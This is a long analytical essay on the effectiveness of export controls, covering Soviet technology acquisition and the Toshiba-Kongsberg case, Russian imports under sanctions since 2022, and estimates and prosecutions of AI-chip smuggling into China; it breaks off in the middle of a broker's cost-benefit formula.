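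*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes how the Soviet Union got round these controls. The report names no author, but the CIA probably wrote it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told one recipient that the report's graphics and style might look familiar. The report relies heavily on the Soviet agencies' own estimates of what they had gained, and it was meant to persuade Western governments to tighten their controls, so its more dramatic claims need some caution.

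The Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production, ran one of two Soviet programmes for obtaining Western technology, the one that sought designs. Twelve ministries sent it requests for Western equipment and documents, and it passed the requests it approved to the KGB, the military intelligence service GRU and other collectors. It set aside about half a billion roubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year for purchases. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors brought in more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. Soviet engineers modelled their Ryad computers on IBM's 370 series, and they copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they kept most of its part number.

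The second programme bought equipment in bulk for production lines, mostly through private brokers. American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that helped divert equipment this way. In one year in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 diffusion furnaces, which alter the electrical properties of silicon. Over about a decade, it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment, some of which CoCom did not control. Traders also shipped finished chips to the Soviet bloc, perhaps as many as 100 million a year.

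Some deals failed. In late 1983 Richard Mueller, a West German broker who at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries, tried to send the Soviet Union seven large American VAX computers, which engineers could use to design chips. Sweden and West Germany seized much of the equipment on the way.

### Why Soviet computing stayed behind

Soviet collectors met about a third of the commission's requests each year, in full or in part. This is weak evidence that Western controls and counterintelligence worked, although the Office of the Secretary of Defense considered it strong. Requests could also go unmet for lack of time or money, and collectors kept pursuing unmet requests in later years. About three-quarters of the acquisitions the Soviets valued most had probably been under some form of Western control, so the controls did not reliably protect the most useful items.

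The lag in chip-making is more informative. By the American estimate, the West's lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, largely because of the imported equipment. If that is right, a shortage of machines had been holding Soviet industry back, and controls that made machines harder to get had delayed it.

The remaining lag was large. The number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every two years, so a country four to six years behind would be making chips with a quarter to an eighth as many. The 1985 document attributes the lag to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. Soviet basic research was good, but factories struggled to mass-produce advanced devices. The Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon before 1980, while it was still legal to do so, but good raw material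 did not solve this problem.

The same planned economy made tanks, artillery and explosives about as good as the West's, or slightly better. Soviet designers had long preferred weapons that labour-intensive factories could build and soldiers with little training could maintain, but nobody can make advanced chips that way. Central planning therefore did the most harm in an industry that CoCom also restricted, so its effects are hard to separate from the embargo's. CoCom covered the whole Soviet bloc, so there is no similar economy with free access to Western machines for comparison.

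Copying also guaranteed some delay, because engineers could only copy chips that already existed. Copying worked well enough for simple chips, but the American analysts expected it to get much harder once a chip had hundreds of thousands of connections, and thought the gap might then widen again.

Stolen designs seem to have improved Soviet weapons more than they shortened their development. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved them about five years of development. Yet analysts concluded that the time needed to field an advanced weapon had stayed about the same, because designers used what they learned to make the weapons more sophisticated.

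The Soviet Union probably needed so much Western equipment because of central planning and poor manufacturing. Controls then made that equipment more expensive and slower to arrive. Like a badly run nuclear programme, an industry that cannot easily build substitutes loses more time when it cannot buy equipment.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

A single sale of machine tools may have done more damage than millions of smuggled chips. In about 1980, Soviet buyers wanted milling machines that could cut very smooth submarine propellers, which are quieter and so harder to detect. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* names the buyer as Tekmashimport, a trade organisation linked to the KGB. No CoCom member could legally sell such machines to the Soviet Union, but the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine wanted the $17 million contract, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

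Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that Toshiba Machine got eight machines past Japanese export inspectors in two shipments by giving them new model numbers and describing them as simple devices for boring holes. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. After the sale came to light in 1987, a Norwegian inquiry found that several Western companies had long been helping the Soviet Union get technology with military uses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

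The Pentagon claimed that the machines had made Soviet submarines much quieter and that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, almost sixty times the value of the contract. But the Pentagon had a stake in this claim. In the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, a former CIA participant recalls that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's information to argue for much more spending on submarines. Soviet collectors had also obtained other equipment for quieting submarines, including an acoustic analyser, so the propellers were probably only one reason for any reduction in noise.

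Each milling machine could cut propellers for years, so two shipments that got past inspectors were enough. A missile factory, by contrast, soon needs another shipment of chips, which gives the authorities another chance to intercept one. In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Wrubel treated the case as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings and proposed ways to make its controls more effective.

### Russia's imports since 2022

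After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other governments banned many exports to it. They later drew up a common list of the 50 types of goods that matter most for weapons, including integrated circuits, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics, so researchers have had to choose between two imperfect sources, mirror data and Russia's own customs records. Mirror data add up what other countries report selling to Russia, while the customs records are sold by commercial providers. Korhonen and Simola (2024), in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, used mirror data at the Bank of Finland to study technology imports.

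In December 2022 the US Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70 per cent, but customs records that Reuters had bought showed the declared value of Russia's chip imports rising sharply, according to The Moscow Times (2022).

*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) compared both sources for integrated circuits. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) matched Russian customs records with about 72,000 bans, each covering one product from one country, and compared how imports of banned and permitted goods changed after the invasion. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) calculated for each product whether other suppliers had made up for the lost imports. The newest figures are in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study by the KSE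 Institute in Kyiv that uses mirror data on the 50 listed goods.

| Study | Records | Goods and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kossek and Stewart | Mirror data | Integrated circuits, 2022–23 | Value two to three times lower than before the invasion |
| Kossek and Stewart | Russian customs | Integrated circuits, 2023 | About $200–300 million a month, up from $50–150 million |
| Egorov and colleagues | Russian customs | All banned products, to end of 2023 | Down 27% relative to similar permitted products |
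| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Commercial trade database | Strategic products, 2021 and 2023 | New suppliers fully replaced the lost imports for 73% of products |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Mirror data | The 50 listed goods, to 2025 | Value down by more than half for an extended period |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Emlinger and Lefebvre count products, so one type of bearing counts as much as all processors. Egorov and colleagues measure the fall in imports of banned goods relative to similar goods that remained legal. Russia's wartime demand for electronics could have raised imports of banned goods in absolute terms even as they fell relative to permitted ones.

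The conflict over integrated circuits is harder to resolve. Exporters have reason to hide sales that could bring sanctions on them, which would make mirror data too low. Risinger and Hilgenstock had no reports from the United Arab Emirates and only partial ones from Hong Kong. They estimate that their data still cover 97 to 98 per cent of Russia's imports, but their figures show that Hong Kong replaced much of the supply of processors. The customs records overstate the number of chips if prices rose. Kossek and Stewart found that the weight of the imported chips fell slightly while their value rose. Weight is a crude measure, but it suggests that Russia was getting almost as many chips as before and paying much more for them.

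Later customs records are less useful. The Insider found that records for these goods disappeared from the Russian data at the end of 2024, although specialist importers kept trading. It believes the omission was deliberate.

### The countries the goods passed through

By Risinger and Hilgenstock's count, China's share of Russia's imports of the 50 listed goods has risen from 25 to 30 per cent before the war to between 75 and 85 per cent now. Simola (2023) had already found, in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, that China was by far Russia's largest source of technology products.

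Many of these goods came from Western factories. Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs records, which list both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it. They found that imports of banned products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 per cent, and that about two-thirds of the increase was goods made in countries that had banned their sale to Russia. Chips from Chinese companies still accounted for less than 10 per cent of Russia's integrated circuits by value, according to Kossek and Stewart. Small trading companies, mainly in Hong Kong and mainland China, bought Western chips from distributors and sent them on, and when the United States sanctioned one company, another soon replaced it.

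Early on, some goods reached Russia through its smaller neighbours. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) found that European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose as direct exports to Russia collapsed, especially for banned goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little sign that the 50 most critical goods took this route on a large scale, except for some electronics and network equipment. By 2025, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China together accounted for about 86 per cent of shipments of battlefield goods, according to The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline*.

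### What Russia paid

Rising prices are the clearest sign that the controls had an effect, though estimates of its size differ widely. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* reports on a 2025 study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, which found that the prices of controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 per cent for Russia between 2021 and 2024 and by 9 per cent for other buyers. Russia spent 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13 per cent fewer of them, so the average price about doubled. Turkish sellers charged Russia 25 to 55 per cent more than other buyers.

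Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that Russia paid about four times as much as China's other customers for Chinese goods in 2025, a premium of about 300 per cent. But across all suppliers, they found that Russia paid less than 50 per cent above the world price for most of the war. Other suppliers charged Russia little extra for the most valuable groups of goods, and sold it some at a discount.

Both figures depend heavily on method. Customs data give an average price for a broad category, so a buyer that orders better versions appears to pay a premium. In 2021, before most of the controls, Russia already paid China more than other buyers did. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes, and they note that the overall premium seems to have fallen in recent months.

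Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that prices of strategic goods rose by 122 per cent. They attribute most of the general rise in Russia's import prices to suppliers who raised their margins after Western competitors left. Russia also switched to cheaper sources, which they interpret as a sign of lower quality. Lower quality is plausible because imports from the sanctioning countries cost 78 per cent more on average in 2021, but nobody has tested the goods themselves on this scale.

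Machine tools are the only group among the 50 listed goods whose imports grew. Before the war Russia bought nearly all of them from the countries that now ban such sales. It has since bought Chinese machines at a premium of about 300 per cent, so some of the growth may reflect higher prices. Still, the growth shows that machines are not always easier to control than chips, since Russia had another supplier able to make them.

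### Missiles and drones

Russia produced more weapons despite the higher prices. The Cipher Brief puts Russia's 2025 output at more than 2,400 cruise and ballistic missiles and over 1.5 million drones. It quotes the analyst John Hardie, who says that evading the controls helped Russia increase production of some weapons more than Western governments had first expected. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, likewise judge that the arms industry has held up better than most analysts predicted in 2022, and name China as a key reason.

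Western parts are still reaching Russia, and quickly. *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Russia's ballistic missiles contain dozens of American and European components. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, told Interfax-Ukraine (*Presidential commissioner*) that a drone shot down on 12 August contained 96 foreign parts, seven of them made in 2026. Those seven went from a foreign factory to a Russian one and then into Ukraine in less than eight months.

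Vlasiuk's examples also show that some weapons have little need for modern chips. One missile circuit board contained a Texas Instruments processor marked 1986 and AMD chips from 1996. However, Russia has struggled to replace even old foreign parts with its own. He says Russia replaced the American processors in its Kinzhal missiles with Russian chips in 2023, but a missile shot down in May 2026 had American ones again. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia keeps using American components in ballistic, cruise missiles*, he dates a similar failed attempt to 2025. Vlasiuk works for a government at war with Russia and wants stricter controls, but other investigators could check both the dates on the chips and the return to American processors.

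Some controls seem to work on particular parts. According to UNIAN, Vlasiuk told the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform that Dutch components had almost vanished from new drones, and credited cooperation with partner governments. Russian designers may also have switched parts for their own reasons.

A high price for chips matters little when they are a small part of a weapon's cost. Suppose that a missile costs $1 million to build and contains $20,000 worth of foreign electronics. If the price of the electronics quadruples, the missile costs $1,060,000, and a budget that paid for 100 missiles now pays for 94. This example is invented, but it shows why a state can pay a 300 per cent premium for electronics and still increase missile output.

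A missile factory can use chips of decades-old design that distributors sell legally in most of the world, but a data centre for training AI models needs thousands of the latest chips, which only a few companies can make. Because those chips account for much of the data centre's cost, a price premium would reduce the number it could buy far more than it would for a missile factory.

### Whether higher cost counts as success

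Critics of the controls on Russia point to the rerouted goods and growing weapons output. They argue that if a government can replace its suppliers within a year, the ban mainly moves business from Western firms to Chinese ones.

Emlinger and Lefebvre reply that the purpose of such bans is to make goods harder and more expensive to get. They argue that, except for a few very sensitive products, bans cannot reasonably aim to stop imports, especially when only some countries take part. Kossek and Stewart also treat Russia's higher costs and more complicated purchasing as evidence that the controls work.

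The best evidence for this reply comes from Egorov and colleagues, who linked customs records to the accounts of more than two million Russian firms. Firms that had imported goods before the war that were later banned lost 14 per cent of their revenue relative to other firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20 per cent. The value of the government contracts they won fell by 31 per cent. Revenue also fell at firms that had ever taken part in military procurement.

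But Russian law allows firms to withhold accounts that might reveal state secrets, so some of the most important arms makers may be missing from the data. The government can also direct scarce parts to missile factories and leave civilian firms short. The economy could then suffer losses while missile output kept rising.

The defenders' reply also sets a low standard for success, because almost any ban raises prices. Kossek and Stewart's customs figures suggest that Russia spent around $250 million a month on integrated circuits in 2023, compared with perhaps $100 million before the war. If higher prices explain the whole difference, the controls cost Russia roughly $1.8 billion a year. That is a lot of money for chips, but a government fighting a war of this size can pay it. The delay was also short. Customs records show that monthly chip imports reached a peak of almost $300 million in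 December 2022, ten months after the invasion, and Russia seems to have stockpiled chips beforehand.

Russia could buy microelectronics despite the controls because China was willing to sell them. According to The Moscow Times, a person close to the Russian government told Reuters that Russia could not have made a single missile without Chinese technology. The Soviet Union had no comparable supplier because nearly all the leading makers of chips and chip-making machines were in CoCom countries. It had to rely on spies, brokers and dishonest firms, and remained several years behind.

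Western governments have tried to make China's banks and traders less willing to help Russia. In December 2023 the United States authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China. If the threat of sanctions had driven some sellers away, the price should have risen, unless the threat also reduced what Russia was able to buy.

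## How do controlled AI chips reach Chinese users, and in what quantity?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents of controlled chips into China, roughly a third of the compute in the country. This is the central estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The true amount could be less than half or more than double that. Chinese companies have also rented controlled chips in foreign data centres, which was largely legal until November 2026 and which Epoch does not count as smuggling.

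### The American controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The controls required a licence to export chips above certain performance thresholds to China, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed just below the thresholds. On 17 October 2023, BIS released new rules that covered more of these chips and extended the controls to Middle Eastern countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies operating abroad.

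Later rules covered chip components and the factories that make chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to the export controls. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for factories that produce or package advanced chips for other firms.

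In January 2025 the Biden administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for exports of advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May, days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce it. In April it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted that restriction in July and agreed in late 2025 to licensed sales of the more powerful H200. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that companies in countries such as Singapore could meanwhile buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence and rent the computing power to Chinese firms.

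The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes part of that gap. It requires a licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that until then, exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

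### Diversion, resale and rental

Brokers divert chips in two main ways, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security study. Some use shell companies to buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries, then re-export them. Others set up a cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from chip makers or server builders, and send some of the chips on to China. A cloud company has a good reason to order thousands of chips, so its purchases attract less suspicion than those of an unknown trading firm.

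Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, Epoch notes, so sellers there have little need to hide. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and in August the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. CNAS researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and two sellers could easily have been advertising the same chips.

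Buyers want controlled chips because they are faster and more plentiful than the legal alternatives, and because more software runs on them. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was publicly known. Only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies rented controlled chips abroad, including in Southeast Asia. Epoch's total leaves out rented chips, so it understates how much compute Chinese companies can use.

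The November rule requires a data centre anywhere in the world to get authorisation before it provides a "significant" volume of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

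The restriction also covers chips that data centres installed before the rule. Operators that were already renting more than the threshold to such companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial systems that recommend products or videos. Companies can still rent smaller amounts, and some may try to spread their work across several data centres, although the threshold applies to the combined total for data centres that share computing work.

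The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. It is too early to know how much rental the rule will stop.

### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch estimated how much compute was smuggled in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and of chips on sale in China. The two estimates should in principle match, since a smuggler has to divert every chip before anyone can resell it. Epoch used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from a plausible range. The results give a median and a 90 per cent interval, the range that Epoch thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

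To estimate diversion, Epoch's researchers listed cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90 per cent of that compute comes from two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000). Bloomberg had reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, so some 50,000 seemed to be missing.

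Missing chips have not necessarily gone to China. Epoch therefore assumed that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips had arrived there, and between half and all of the Super Micro servers. To allow for false or exaggerated reports, it also assumed that about 80 per cent of what remained was accurate.

Epoch then divided the result by the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators had detected. It puts this share at 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note, with a median of about 25 per cent in both.

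A rough calculation shows the effect of this assumption. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Taking 80 per cent of that total reduces it to 152,000.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 |
| 25% | 608,000 |
| 60% | 253,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

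Epoch's full simulation gave a median of about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The difference between its two ranges matters only at the low end, where raising the detection rate from 60 to 80 per cent cuts the total by a quarter.

Epoch's median detection rate of 25 per cent comes partly from research on other crimes. Epoch cites detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. But the comparison with other crimes is loose. Investigators probably find large schemes more easily than small ones, and two large schemes dominate Epoch's list. If those were the largest of all, investigators may have found well over a quarter of all smuggled chips, and the total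 would be lower than Epoch estimates. On the other hand, some investigations were probably still secret when Epoch made its list, which would make the total higher.

Epoch's resale estimate starts by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells, a method it took from CNAS. For 2024, Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips, figures near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, they would sell 120,000 chips a year in total.

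For 2025, Epoch widened the range to between 20 and 200 vendors because there was less reporting on how many there were. It also allowed for much bigger vendors between April and July, while the H20 was restricted. The *Financial Times* had reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through a single reseller. The simulation let sales vary across the whole market as well as for individual vendors.

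Some buyers arrange their own imports without using a reseller that a journalist could find. Epoch assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through visible resellers, and increased its estimate to cover the rest. In the example above, this would raise the estimate from 120,000 chips to about 146,000. The full resale simulation for both years gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

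Finally, Epoch took a weighted average of the diversion and resale results, draw by draw, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is about 660,000, which is surprisingly close to the resale figure given that weighting. The long tail of very high values in both distributions raises the combined median. Suppose two estimates can each be 200, 500 or 1,600 with equal probability. Each has a median of 500, but the median of their nine possible averages is 900, because a single high value pulls up an average.

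Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That is probably somewhat too narrow, because averaging narrows the interval correctly only to the extent that the estimates' errors are independent, and these partly overlap. Five cases on the diversion list also appear on the resale list, and the large reseller in the *Financial Times* report sold Super Micro servers.

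Epoch's figures allow a rough check of its comparison with China's other compute. Epoch says the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling allegations are about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal supply of around 1.2 million. If another 660,000 were smuggled, the smuggled share of the total would be 35 per cent. At the ends of that estimate's interval, the share would be about 19 or 57 per cent.

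The same 660,000 was only about 3 per cent of the world's compute, and close to what the American company xAI had at the time. Smuggling therefore had little effect on global supply, although it was very important to China's.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated smuggling for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, estimated it for 2025. The table uses the figures from Epoch's comparison.

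| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
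| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the totals, because medians of skewed distributions don't add.

Epoch's estimate for 2025 is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips, but 54 per cent higher in compute. Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled that year were B200s or B300s, from Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell series, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Epoch's assumption has some support. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro scheme moved B200s from April 2025, and the *Financial Times* found them widely available in China.

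The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch are similar in size, but this does less to confirm them than it would if they were independent. ChinaTalk projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward, and Epoch used CNAS's ranges for the number of vendors and their sales. All three also rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. If the reporters believed sellers who exaggerated their business, all three estimates would be too high.

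CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. Epoch's estimate of a third is much higher mainly because it includes 2025, when Epoch estimates that smuggled compute tripled. Rising supply of faster chips explains some of that growth. The restriction of the H20 probably contributed too, by sending some buyers from legal sellers to smugglers. Demand on the grey market seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction.

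### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as though for its own use. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

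Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants ended up there, but they give no total. Press reports often put the value of the smuggled servers at $2.5 billion, which is roughly the value of all the servers Company-1 bought between 2024 and 2025. At Epoch's ratio of compute to price for the whole $2.5 billion, servers worth $510 million would contain about 29,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the amount Epoch lists for the case before its discounts.

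Prosecutors also accuse the defendants of deceiving inspectors. When Super Micro's own compliance staff came to check on the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. They allegedly put out some of the same replicas later for Commerce Department officials. An inspector who counts boxes, or even servers, may therefore learn very little about where the chips are.

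Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three counts of conspiracy and one of obstructing justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, and other outlets). A court will sentence him on 8 September 2027, and Chang has still not appeared (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial is now due in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's or Chang's guilt or how many servers reached China.

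Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company has cut ties with all three men, and in August it said an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November that it was also investigating the company and had received only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive.

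The evidence about Megaspeed is weaker, although the company accounts for almost 40 per cent of the compute on Epoch's list. The US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in late November 2026, after authorities had investigated it for more than two years. The listing blocks future chip shipments to the company but required no criminal trial. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that a criminal investigation was still under way at the beginning of December and could end without charges. If Megaspeed can account for its missing chips, a rough calculation like the one above lowers the diversion estimate from 608,000 H100-equivalents to about 430,000.

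Nvidia says it has followed the law. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told members of Congress on 1 December that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Prosecutors have demanded information from Nvidia about both cases, but people familiar with the investigations told The Straits Times that prosecutors regard the company as a witness.

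Huang's statement is compatible with large-scale smuggling, since it concerns what Nvidia believed about its customers, and Company-1 bought its servers from Super Micro. For years, he had also said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China, which is harder to defend now that Sun has admitted to a conspiracy to smuggle servers. Huang once remarked that one of Nvidia's systems weighed almost 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a pocket, but heavy servers are easy to send by plane or ship.

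### The Lui case and the C4ADS records

In early October 2026, police in California arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the small technology company Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. He allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send them on to China. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Court documents listed no lawyer for him at the time of his arrest, and the newspaper could not reach him for comment.

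One order in the case involved 27 servers with H100 chips, for which Earthmade agreed to pay an American manufacturer about $7.6 million. A packing list showed that the servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that soon afterwards one of Lui's partners wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

The case became public five months after Epoch published its estimate, so it was part of the smuggling whose scale Epoch had to guess. If the whole $300 million was spent on servers of this type, which usually hold eight chips, it would have bought about 8,500 H100s, slightly fewer than in the third-largest case on Epoch's list. A scheme of that size apparently ran through 2024 without becoming public for well over a year, which gives some support to Epoch's assumption that much smuggling was still undetected. But one more case of this size raises the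 known total by only 3 per cent.

Trade and purchasing records provide evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or reporters. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips were often a small part of larger contracts, which C4ADS says passed through companies without proper credentials.

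C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth a total of $13.4 million, an average of about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server in the Lui order. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed and found a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China.

These amounts are tiny compared with Epoch's estimate. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and smugglers have good reason not to name them, so its figures are a minimum. The figures are more useful for showing who buys the chips and by what routes. India, for instance, is not among the five countries in the November rule, so some of the trade through Malaysia may move there.

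### What a smuggler earns

Epoch puts resale prices in China at 1.5 to 2 times the original price. At those prices, Lui's 27 servers, bought for $7.6 million, would have sold for $11.4 million to $15.2 million, leaving $3.8 million to $7.6 million before other costs. Two deals on Epoch's list suggest that the mark-up varies. Chips that had cost about $50 million sold for $103 million, slightly more than double, while chips that had cost $180 million sold for $230 million, a mark-up of 28 per cent. At 28 per cent, the 27 servers would have earned $2.1 million before other costs.

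The people involved have to share this money and pay for freight, storage and false paperwork. They also risk prison. The most serious charge in the Super Micro case, conspiracy to violate the export control law, carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

Suppose that a broker has a 25 per cent chance of conviction and would lose the profit if convicted. The deal is worth it to him if

0.75 × G > 0.25 × L

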